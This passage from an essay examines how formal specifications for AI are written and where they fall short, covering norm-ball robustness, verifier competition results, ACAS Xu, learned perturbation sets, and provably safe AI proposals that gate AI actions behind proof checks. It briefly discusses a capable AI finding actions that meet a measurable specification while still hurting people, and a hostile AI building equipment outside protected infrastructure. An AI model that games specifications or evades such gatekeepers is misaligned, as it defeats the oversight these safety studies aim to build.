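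### Whether showing consequences to people does most of the work

One might object that this limitation hardly matters if a prover can find revealing cases, like the train that leaves with its door open, and a person only has to accept or reject them.

If one of 1,000 candidate specifications is right, ten answers are enough to find it, provided each question divides the remaining candidates in half (2¹⁰ = 1,024). A strong prover would be good at finding such questions. It could also spare people from reading formulas. Shahar Maoz presented an experiment at the seminar in which 181 participants found formulas harder to understand when they contained many negations and operators. Pamela Zave reported that 62% of the code in her formal model of computer networks exists only to validate the model. A prover could perhaps take over much of that validation.

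People don't always learn much from counterexamples. Alcino Cunha described a large study of students learning to write specifications in the Alloy language, using a teaching tool that can draw a counterexample when a student makes a mistake. Neither counterexamples nor any other hints in the study improved what the students remembered later, and only hints that gave the exact location of the error improved their immediate performance. Experts would probably do better with counterexamples, although Fonseca and colleagues admit that the gap in IronFleet's specification wasn't obvious to them at first.

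The ten questions also help only if the right specification is among the 1,000 candidates. Participants at the seminar suggested that language models could help experts with this by proposing edge cases and failures the experts had overlooked. They thought non-experts shouldn't rely on such suggestions, because non-experts can't tell which ones are right.

The objection is still largely right about errors that a few well-chosen examples can expose, as in the sample specification of clamp. For those errors, the prover could do most of the work, and someone who has the missing knowledge could supply it in a few seconds. If the system showed that an input of 0 with limits of 1 and 10 gives 1, a programmer would probably approve, because clamp is supposed to do that, but a nurse who knew that the numbers were doses would not.

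## Norm-ball robustness as a specification for neural networks

A programmer who learns why nurses enter 0 can correct the specification of clamp in one line. Nobody knows how to write even a first draft of a specification for a neural network that recognizes stop signs. It should require the network to answer "stop sign" exactly when the image shows one. The network receives an image as thousands of numbers, so the specification would need a formula that determines from those numbers whether the image shows a stop sign. Nobody has such a formula, and anyone who did could use it instead of the network.

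*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) divides a verification problem into a system, its environment and a specification, and treats finding a suitable way to formalize them as one of the biggest challenges in verifying AI. Most researchers have avoided this challenge by proving a simpler property, local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer.

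### The definition, with two pixels

Let x₀ be an input, usually a photo from a test set. The network is robust at x₀ if:

> For every x with ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε, the network gives x the same label as x₀.

The norm ‖x − x₀‖ₚ measures the size of the change from x₀ to x, and ε (epsilon) is the largest change allowed. The inputs within ε of x₀ form a norm ball. The value of p determines how the change is measured. The most common choice is ℓ∞, which takes the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. ℓ₂ is ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ₁ adds up the absolute changes in all coordinates.

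Suppose a classifier has two inputs, the brightnesses x₁ and x₂ of two pixels, each from 0 to 1. It answers A if the score 3x₁ − 4x₂ is positive and B otherwise. At x₀ = (0.8, 0.25), the score is 2.4 − 1 = 1.4, so the answer is A.

Under ℓ∞, each pixel can change by up to ε. The worst case makes the first pixel darker and the second brighter, which lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The answer stays A as long as 7ε is less than 1.4, so ε must be below 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the pixels can reach (0.6, 0.45), where the score is 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 and the answer becomes B. The other norms give different limits:

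| Norm | Worst change of size ε | Largest drop in the score | Robust if |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Both pixels change by ε | 7ε | ε < 0.2 |
| ℓ₂ | Both change, in the proportion 3 to 4 | 5ε | ε < 0.28 |
| ℓ₁ | Only the second pixel changes | 4ε | ε < 0.35 |

Researchers also use ℓ₀, which counts how many inputs change, regardless of how much each one changes. This classifier isn't robust to changing a single pixel, because setting the first pixel to 0 makes the score −1.

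### How verifiers prove robustness

Real networks have many layers, most of which apply a function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero. A verifier starts with the range of each input and works out a range for every number in the first layer, then in the second, and so on. If the score for the right label is certain to stay above the others, the network is robust.

For example, suppose a network has one input, x, and answers A if its score is positive:

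> a = ReLU(2x − 1)
>
> b = ReLU(1 − 2x)
>
> score = 0.3 − a − b

Let x₀ be 0.5 and ε be 0.1, so that x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Then a and b each lie between 0 and 0.2, and the score is at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This bound doesn't prove that the answer is always A, but it is too pessimistic because a and b are never positive at the same time. The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the interval at 0.5. If x is at most 0.5, a is 0 and the score is at least 0.1. If x is at least 0.5, b is 0 and the score is also at least 0.1. Together, the two cases prove that the network is robust.

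This splitting is called branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools combine it with linear bounds, which track both each number's range and how it depends on earlier numbers. Each split can double the number of cases, so the tools run out of time on hard problems.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on five sets of image problems were:

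| Problems | Size of the networks | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million parameters | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, ε = 1/255 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Apart from the traffic-sign networks, the transformers were the hardest to prove robust. They use the same basic design as large language models but have only two or three layers, so size is evidently not the main difficulty. The three middle sets leave out problems that a basic method could solve, so the success rates on ordinary images would be higher.

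These results are weaker than proofs in Isabelle or Lean. The tools report answers without proofs that anyone else can check, and a tool loses points for a false claim of robustness only if somebody finds a counterexample. One tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, and nobody refuted any of them, but the organizers penalized ten of its answers on other problems. Many verifiers also treat the network's numbers as exact, although computers round them. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

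The second-place tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. AI can therefore already write good provers for this kind of theorem, which makes it more pressing to ask whether the theorem is worth proving.

### A specification without a stop sign in it

Local robustness became a standard specification largely because people can write it down without defining a stop sign. A program can generate thousands of these specifications in a minute by filling in the formula with a network, a photo and a value of ε. As with memory safety, the definition is the same for every application, so a proof-only system could state and prove robustness theorems about a traffic-sign network without any knowledge of traffic.

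The theorem still depends on two pieces of evidence about the world, the photos themselves and someone's choice of an ε small enough that every image in the ball deserves the same label. The mathematics does not determine how large that ε can be.

### The true label can change inside the ball

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed what happens when ε is too large. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Given an image, their program found a similar image of a different digit, rotated or shifted it to align with the original, and changed the original to resemble it as closely as ε allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary images. The researchers counted an alteration as successful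 if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit.

With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, each pixel can change by up to 40% of the range from black to white. At this limit, the program changed the digit in 37% of cases and the researcher did so in 88%. At 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

They then tested a network that other researchers had certified at ε = 0.4. The certificate guaranteed the correct label throughout the ball for 87% of the test images. But the network agreed with the human labellers on only 63% of the program's images and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof correctly guaranteed that the network would keep its answer, and the network did so even when the digit had changed.

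Training for robustness made such mistakes more common. Of the images that the program successfully altered at 0.3, an ordinary network classified 33% as the new digit, and a network trained to be robust at 0.3 classified none that way.

The researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had achieved robustness to such large changes. Certified balls are much smaller for colour photos. The competition's problems for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, include values of ε from 1/255 to 8/255, or at most about 3% of the range. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. The objection is therefore weak against today's theorems about photos, but it limits how far researchers can improve them by increasing ε.

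The same paper proves that a perfect measure of distance would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Such a measure would always put an image closer to every image with the same true label than to any image with a different label. One could then classify digits by keeping one labeled example of each and giving every new image the label of the nearest example. That label would always be right, because every example of another digit would be farther away. Anyone with such a measure would therefore have a perfect classifier and would no longer need to verify the network.

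### Harmless changes can lie outside it

A norm ball also leaves out many changes that people barely notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that moving an image sideways by one pixel is a large change in all of these norms. In an image of black and white stripes one pixel wide, this shift swaps black and white at every pixel, which is the largest possible change, yet the picture looks the same. Turning a camera slightly or adding light fog can also change nearly every pixel by much more than 8/255.

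Since the ball is too large in some directions and too small in others, changing ε can't fix both problems. In an example from Tramèr's group, replacing the goldfinch in a photo with a pineapple is an ℓ₂ change of 19, and so is adding random noise that people can't see. A network robust to all changes of this size would still call the pineapple a goldfinch.

### Only the chosen photos count

A proof of robustness at one image covers only the ball around that image. A new photo of a stop sign, taken from a different angle on a different day, will almost never fall inside the ball around an old one. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 lets each pixel vary over at most a fifth of its range, so the ball fills at most 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the space of possible images, or about one part in 10⁵⁴⁸. This figure exaggerates how little the proof covers, because nearly all of that space is meaningless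 noise.

Only a constant classifier could be robust at every possible input. A straight line through the space of images from a picture of a stop sign to a picture of a dog can be divided into steps shorter than ε. If the network is robust at every point, its label can't change at any step, so it must give both pictures the same label. Someone therefore has to choose where to require robustness, and should avoid images near the border between classes. That requires knowing where the borders are, which is most of what the network was supposed to learn.

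### The constant classifier

A network that answers "stop sign" to everything meets the definition at every photo and for every ε. It is like the sorting program that always returns the empty list, except that here only a useless program could meet the requirement everywhere.

Researchers usually exclude it by also requiring the network to label x₀ correctly. They then report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the network's label is correct throughout the ball. This improves the specification, and the improvement comes from the people who labelled the photos. Certified accuracy also shows how hard robustness is to achieve. In one set of competition problems, a CIFAR-10 network trained for ε = 8/255 correctly labelled about 57% of unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 35%.

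### Attackers do not respect ε

Much of the research on robustness is supposed to improve security, and it usually assumes an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and couldn't find a compelling one. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. Spammers create images from scratch. People who stream boxing matches illegally can crop the picture to avoid detection, because their viewers will tolerate it.

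These attackers are still limited by what they want and who is watching. The spammer's image has to advertise something, and someone who disguises his face to get past a camera may also have to get past a guard. A security specification would have to describe such limits, which requires knowledge of the attackers and the people they have to get past.

### What small balls are good for

Robustness at a small ε is still useful as a specification. Gilmer's group accepts that people can't see sufficiently small changes. At 1/255, each colour value can change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the original photo clearly shows a stop sign, so does every image in that ball, and robustness there is therefore necessary for correctness, though far from sufficient.

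A counterexample is often more informative than a proof because it is a specific image that the network gets wrong. The traffic-sign networks in the competition correctly labelled between 82% and 96% of German test images, but α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 robustness claims about them. In those claims, ε ranged from 1 to 15, so people may notice the changes to some of the images, but they would probably still see the same signs.

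Norm-ball robustness can be a poor training target even if it is a necessary condition. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to be robust for an ε below 0.1 were more likely than standard networks to ignore changes to an image that mattered to people. Adding rotated and shifted images to the training data reduced this effect but didn't eliminate it.

Robustness problems are also useful for testing verifiers, and the networks don't have to be able to recognize stop signs for this purpose. One set in the competition, SoundnessBench, contains artificial problems with counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. The organizers penalized one of α,β-CROWN's 60 answers on this set and eight answers from another tool, NeuralSAT.

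Finally, a verifier that can handle every point in a norm ball of pixel values can do the same for a range of speeds, angles or positions. A theorem about those quantities is more meaningful, provided somebody knows which ranges to verify.

### ACAS Xu

Seshia, Desai and colleagues write in their 2018 survey, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, that verification is most meaningful when the specifications are good. Seshia's slides on the survey list several kinds of specification besides local robustness. An input-output relation requires certain outputs for certain inputs. Monotonicity requires the output to consistently rise or consistently fall as some input increases. Semantic invariance requires the output to stay the same under changes that preserve meaning, such as rotations.

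The best-known input-output relations concern ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. A prototype uses 45 small networks with 300 neurons each. Their five inputs are the distance and direction to another aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

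Katz, Barrett and colleagues published ten properties of these networks in 2017. Two of the authors, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, had worked on the collision-avoidance system itself. One property is roughly:

> If the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead, and flying fast towards this one, the advice is not "clear of conflict".

Such a property is easy to formalize because the network's inputs already have meanings. Engineers have encoded each situation as five numbers, so "directly ahead" becomes a range of angles. Someone still had to know which situations call for a warning. The property applies only when both aircraft are flying at around 960 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. It is a good test for absurd answers, but it doesn't show that the network gives warnings in time.

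In the original experiments, some proofs took days. In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 problems, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, within a limit of about two minutes per problem. But a counterexample here doesn't always show a fault in the network. The competition applies the property above to all 45 networks, including three that Katz and colleagues left out when they checked it. Those three handle aircraft that won't come close in altitude for a minute or more, so "clear of conflict" may be good advice.

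Monotonicity can be easier to specify than norm-ball robustness. An engineer can know that more wear should not mean a longer life for an aircraft part without knowing exactly how long the part will last. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the life of such a part, together with robustness, monotonicity and "if-then" properties to check. Seven tools settled all 62 of the resulting problems.

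### Rotation, camera movement and fog

Images need more work, because no single pixel means anything. One approach is to describe a change by a few numbers with a physical meaning. For rotation:

> For every angle θ from −10° to 10°, the network gives the image rotated by θ the same label as the original.

The formula for rotating an image comes from geometry, but the range of angles over which the label should stay the same depends on what the image shows. A handwritten 6 becomes a 9 when turned upside down, while a photo of a coin still shows the same coin after rotation by any angle.

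In MetaRoom, another set of competition problems, the change is a small movement of the camera in a room. The researchers used a detailed 3D scan of the room to calculate how each pixel could change. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems and proved robustness in 93. The specification describes a real event, but the proposers' example movements, about a hundredth of a millimetre and a few ten-thousandths of a degree, are too small to matter to a robot.

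Fog requires some physics. A simple model mixes each pixel's colour with the colour of the fog:

> new colour = t × old colour + (1 − t) × fog colour

The number t falls as the object gets farther away, so distant objects fade first. An ordinary photo doesn't record distances, so someone has to measure or estimate them. The formula also leaves out headlight glare, which is obvious to anyone driving in fog.

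A simulator can supply some of this information. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, in *CAMUS*, argue that vision networks lack useful properties to verify because nobody can formally specify the images they may receive. They propose building specifications from the simulators that developers often already use to train such networks. In a simulator, "a pedestrian is crossing" can be a setting instead of a pattern of pixels. The resulting theorem is about simulated streets, so people must check separately how closely these resemble real ones.

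### Perturbation sets learned from data

For many changes, nobody has a good formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the set of changes from examples instead. They start with pairs of images in which the second is an altered version of the first, such as the same room under different lighting. They train a network g, called a generator, to produce the second image from the first with the help of a short list of numbers, z. The altered versions of an image x are then:

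> S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

The norm ball is still there, but it limits z instead of the pixels. A small change in z might move the light source and alter every pixel in the image. The robustness theorem becomes:

> For every z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, the classifier gives g(z, x₀) the same label as x₀.

Wong and Kolter acknowledge that such a set "lacks the mathematical rigor" of one defined by a formula, so they propose ways to measure its quality. One test is to take a real pair of images and search for a z that makes g reproduce the second image closely. They call this the necessary subset property and can check it on pairs not used to train g. For lighting, the average error was 0.006 on their scale.

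A low error on this test shows that the set isn't too small, at least for the kinds of lighting in the data. But a set containing every possible image would have zero error. A second test therefore requires real alterations to be fairly probable when z is random, which counts against sets full of irrelevant images. Neither test checks that every image in the set should keep the original label. If g could make a room completely dark, for example, the theorem would require the classifier to give a black image the same label as the original photo.

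Verifiers can already handle specifications that depend on learned models. The 2026 competition included four such sets, and these are the best results on each:

| Problems | What the learned model contributes | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted handwriting | A generator slants the digits | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| Aircraft taxiing | A generator stands in for the camera | 59 | 1 | 0 |
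| Distance to a car | One network draws the car, and another estimates its distance | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Safety of chatbots | Language models reword sentences and turn them into lists of numbers | 418 | 662 | 0 |

In the chatbot problems, the aim is to verify a small network that recognizes certain sentences, such as a user asking whether the chatbot is human. The researchers used typing errors, changed words and a language model to produce variations on each sentence. A second language model converted each variation into a point with 30 coordinates. The researchers then drew the smallest box around these points and asked whether the small network gives the right answer throughout the box. A proof covers every point in the box, but some may correspond to no sentence, or to a sentence with a different meaning. A user can also ask the question in a way that falls outside the box, where the proof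 does not apply.

### Whether learning the specification removes the problem

A theorem about S(x) is about two networks, and its connection to real lighting depends entirely on g, which nobody has verified. In Jackson and Zave's terms, g is a domain assumption in the form of a network. Verifying g would require a formal specification of how light behaves in real rooms, and g was trained because no such specification existed.

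Moving the problem may still make it smaller. A model of lighting doesn't have to recognize stop signs, so g might be easier to get right than the classifier. Several projects could share g, as they can share a validated definition of C. People can check g by looking at the images it produces and testing it on new photos, whereas ε = 8/255 doesn't correspond to any event that someone could photograph.

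The risk is greatest when both networks learned from similar data. The car-distance problems are an extreme case because their two networks were trained together. One network draws a car at a requested distance, a second estimates the distance from the drawing, and the specification requires the two distances to agree. If both networks misjudge small cars in the same way, the verifier can prove that the distances agree, and no step of the proof involves a real car. The comparison of C compilers had the same weakness.

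Recent work has made learned specifications easier to write, but not easier to validate. Under the old format for competition problems, researchers had to join the generator and the classifier into one network. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, lets a specification refer to several networks separately, which should make it easier to replace a bad generator and keep the classifier. A proof-only system could then find an image that one generator produces and another doesn't, but it couldn't tell which generator is closer to real lighting.

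A proof-only AI also could not detect what both generators leave out. A set learned from ordinary street photos may not include a stop sign lit by the flashing blue lights of an ambulance. The classifier could be robust over the whole set and still misclassify that sign, and somebody would have to photograph one at night to find out.

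## Specifying safe behaviour of AI systems in the world

A robustness theorem covers only the label that a network gives an image. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what a car or other machine does with that label. AI systems also run programs, give people advice and help design molecules. Two proposals from 2023 and 2024 call for proofs about how such systems affect the world, so somebody would have to specify which effects are acceptable.

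### Machines that demand a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that dangerous machines should refuse any action that comes without a proof of safety. For example, an AI ordering a molecule from a DNA synthesizer would have to send a proof that the molecule meets a safety specification. Secure hardware in the synthesizer would check the proof and reject the order if the check failed. The paper calls this a provable contract and proposes similar ones for drones, for the processors that run AI, and for the factories that make those processors.

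One proposal divides the work of building verified software into four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. AI would do most of this work, but the specification would stay "in the hands of humans", with an advanced AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. That AI couldn't be a proof-only system, because it would have to identify what people might have forgotten.

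Tegmark and Omohundro would let a neural network learn a task, extract an ordinary program from it, and verify that program, because they don't expect to verify large networks directly. Tegmark described a small success in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. An automatic tool turned a network that had learned to add into Python code, and his group then proved that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. Addition, unlike recognizing a stop sign, has a complete mathematical definition, so nobody had to work out what the network should do.

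They also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find that sequence. This is right in principle for a fixed formal model of a finite machine, but it applies only to the property someone has specified.

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier specifications than "don't drive humanity extinct". One is that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, which they consider quite easy to formalize. The contract at the top of their hierarchy, which governs all the others, might encode basic human values, but nobody knows how to write it.

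### World model, safety specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the 17 authors. Each approach has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
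- The verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

In Jackson and Zave's terms, the world model supplies W and the safety specification is part of R. The world model lets one specify that a car doesn't hit anybody. Without it, one can specify only which outputs the system may give for which inputs, for example that the car must brake when its sensor reports an object within ten metres.

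The guarantee may be a probability instead of a certainty. Suppose a plan is provably safe for n steps in the world model, and the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This guarantees only about 37% over 1,000 steps if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9% if ε is one in a million. A controller that acts once a second takes 1,000 steps in less than 17 minutes, so the model has to be extremely reliable. Somebody has to estimate ε from evidence, because the proof does not supply it. An estimate from ordinary use may also be too low for a powerful AI, since the AI's search for good plans could lead to the unusual situations in which the model is wrong.

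People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring safety for all of them. A model for a self-driving car might allow a pedestrian to walk in any direction at up to a certain speed. If the set is too small, it omits things people really do, such as a child running. But if it allows for someone jumping out from behind every parked van, the verifier will reject any car that moves on an ordinary street.

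Harm is difficult to define even with a good model. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. If the specification replaced "harmful" with something measurable, a capable system might find actions that score well and still hurt people. Forbidding advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require the verifier to have a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

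They want society to decide which risks are acceptable, ideally through collective deliberation. AI could propose specifications, criticize them, and find cases where two candidates differ. A proof-only system could find such cases, as with the two formulas for the train door.

Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a nearly proof-only system, which would interact only with a theorem prover and learn only from mathematics and computer science, including texts in ordinary language. They consider its ignorance of the outside world a safety advantage because it limits the system's potential to seek power. But they propose it for the verifier's work, and the world model and safety specification would have to come from elsewhere, so their proposal is consistent with the argument about proof-only AI.

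### The Mars lander

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that neither proposal will give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats any time soon. He starts with a successful use of verification. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used PropCheck to verify the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed that bugs in the program would not make it fail, but it didn't cover the physical process of landing, or even a short circuit in the computer.

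About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis that Dickson cites, programming and software failures account for about 20% of the risk. If these figures are right and the causes don't overlap, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to 40%.

A proof might not even remove the whole 20%. When Mars Polar Lander disappeared in 1999, investigators thought the most likely cause was that its software had registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut down the engines too early. The software's requirements did not mention that jolt. A program can meet such requirements and still crash the spacecraft, much as the reverse-thrust software can fail on a wet runway.

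Dickson argues that proofs concern symbols, and the symbols in a world model only approximate the world. He thinks self-driving cars are a fair test, because lives are at stake and companies have spent millions on them. Formal methods help check the models inside these cars, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

He also says that supporters of these proposals mostly expect failure rates of 0%. That fits much of what Tegmark and Omohundro wrote, including their claim that "physical, digital, and social systems can be precisely modeled as formal systems". It is less fair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition explicitly allows a bound on the probability of failure, though a bound derived from a bad model can be as wrong as a proof of perfect safety.

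### Whether physics already provides the model

Omohundro replied that people already have formal models of everything that matters here. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity together cover all ordinary phenomena. Engineers have higher-level models of fluids, materials and circuits, and some researchers are writing such models in Lean.

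Others in the discussion disagreed about how far this helps. One argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure, because physicists use experiments to choose their approximations. Another answered that an unlimited computer could calculate the freezing point from the known laws. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories.

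I think initial conditions are a bigger problem than the laws of physics. Even a perfect physical theory wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous to people, because that depends on what human cells contain. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and say that people must infer such facts from data. Dickson complains that they leave the most resource-intensive part of modelling to a footnote. He points out that Google researchers spent years mapping about one millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

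Omohundro's other, stronger reply is that engineers should design physical systems so that people can verify them. Programmers already do this with software. They can write programs that are easy to prove correct, even though no algorithm can decide whether every possible program halts. The seL4 researchers are doing something similar when they choose a processor whose cache the kernel can reset in parts. But this works only for things people design, such as a DNA synthesizer, and not for the people whom a virus might infect.

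### The DNA synthesizer

A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that he had attacked a much more ambitious specification than the one proposed. In the commenter's view, nobody needs to prove that DNA is harmless in general, since the proposal was to check narrower questions. The two versions might look like this:

The narrow specification requires that no order x that the machine makes contains a sequence on the list L. The broad specification requires that, for every such order, the risk that x leads to harm is below b.

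Suppose the list L contains only GATTACA. The narrow specification forbids the machine from making CCGATTACATT, which contains that sequence, but allows CCGATTGCATT, which doesn't. The rule is about strings of letters, so a proof-only system could verify a program that enforces it without any information about DNA. Biologists have to supply the list. They also have to decide how similar an order may be to a listed sequence, because changing a letter may or may not make a pathogen harmless.

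The commenter and Dickson are each right about different passages. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which is the narrow version. But one of their worked examples requires a machine to reject any sequence that could be used to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to design only molecules that are "provably safe for humans". Dickson's objection applies to these broader versions.

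Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for one very simple cell with two billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that the broad version would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

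Dickson's argument shows that precise prediction is out of reach, but a safety bound doesn't always require it. A synthesizer could make only sequences that biologists had already approved. This would need no simulation, though it would stop most research on new vaccines. Even a machine that makes nothing satisfies both versions. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this by also requiring the machine to accept useful orders, but then the specification has to distinguish a vaccine researcher's order from a dangerous one. Cautious rules can therefore make up for some of the missing biological knowledge, but they also reject useful orders.

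Even the narrow theorem applies only to the machine it describes. Dickson asks how a buyer would know that the synthesizer in the laboratory has the same circuits as the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. That could help, but someone would still have to inspect the factory and test the sensors.

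### A program that harms no other system

Another participant in the discussion with Omohundro chose an example with no biology in it. Imagine trying to prove that a program never triggers an unknown bug in some old database server elsewhere on the internet. Each message the program sends might be perfectly ordinary, and the server might crash only after an unlucky sequence of them. For a program P, the specification would be something like:

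> For every system E on the internet, E keeps working properly whatever P sends it.

If E can be any possible system, only a program that sends nothing will satisfy this, because for any message P might send, some possible system crashes on receiving it. Trying to guarantee a requirement in every possible environment raises the same difficulty.

If E is restricted to existing systems, the prover needs the code of all of them, and nobody has that. It also needs a definition of "working properly" for each one. For example, a message that deletes a file harms a company that needed the file but helps one that asked for the deletion, though both companies' servers may behave identically.

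A programmer could write a narrower rule that lets P contact only five approved servers and send each at most ten correctly formed messages a minute. This rule is easy to formalize and would prevent many attacks, but it would still allow a correctly formed message that triggers a bug in one of the servers.

Specifying the receiving systems is more promising. The owner of a database can require that no message from a stranger crashes it or changes its data, and can try to prove this for every possible message without knowing anything about P. Omohundro similarly says he wants to protect software, hardware and other infrastructure from attacks by AI. This approach replaces an almost impossible specification with a very large number of ordinary ones, each written by somebody who knows what the system is for.

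It would not prevent all harm. P might send a convincing false invoice that every server delivers correctly and an accountant pays. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a hostile AI might build its own equipment outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, especially before provably safe systems are widespread.

### Safeguarded AI

A British government programme, Safeguarded AI, has also moved towards protecting infrastructure. Dalrymple started it at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) with £59 million. He wanted to show that AI could be economically useful under mathematical safety guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that companies should release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which would check what the AI does against a world model and a specification. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers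 awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) described nine teams that would work on quantitative guarantees for safety-critical uses.

The plan has since changed a great deal. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialized AI for the programme. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he now expected general models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for AI that controls physical systems. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

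Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds tools that help AI agents produce verified work, and applies them first to cybersecurity. It is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, according to its main page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

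Specifications are a central concern in the new plan. As proving becomes easier, Ammann writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which humans have to understand and audit. She wants tools that help people state their goals and see edge cases and hidden assumptions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the list of expected attacks may omit real ones. The call therefore provides for a separate team to attack each verified system for one week in every eight. It also offers advice from people who run critical infrastructure, because their practical knowledge is "essential to getting specifications right".

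The call covers only attacks that work by sending data to a computer. It excludes attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems, compromise suppliers or measure a chip's physical side effects. ARIA cites an estimate that 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers. As with the Mars missions, even perfect proofs would not prevent most of the losses, though ARIA still expects the benefit to be enormous.

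Some earlier work in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme deals more directly with world models. The programme funded 22 theory projects, mainly to define languages in which people and AI systems could write world models and specifications. These languages can be very useful, but they contain no facts about any particular power grid or hospital. For a project on the supply of medicines, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and used what it learned to build models.

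### Whether formal verification is overrated

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library that about a million programmers use. He likes formal verification and wants it to be part of safety research, but thinks its supporters claim too much. He gives three reasons.

His first argument is that large networks are far too complicated to verify. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, and a proof that treats its rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real network. The largest network in the 2026 competition for neural-network verifiers was far smaller than that, which supports his argument. But Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a verifier that checks each output before anyone uses it, instead of verifying the network itself. For the narrow DNA specification, this means checking a string of letters, however complicated the network that suggested it.

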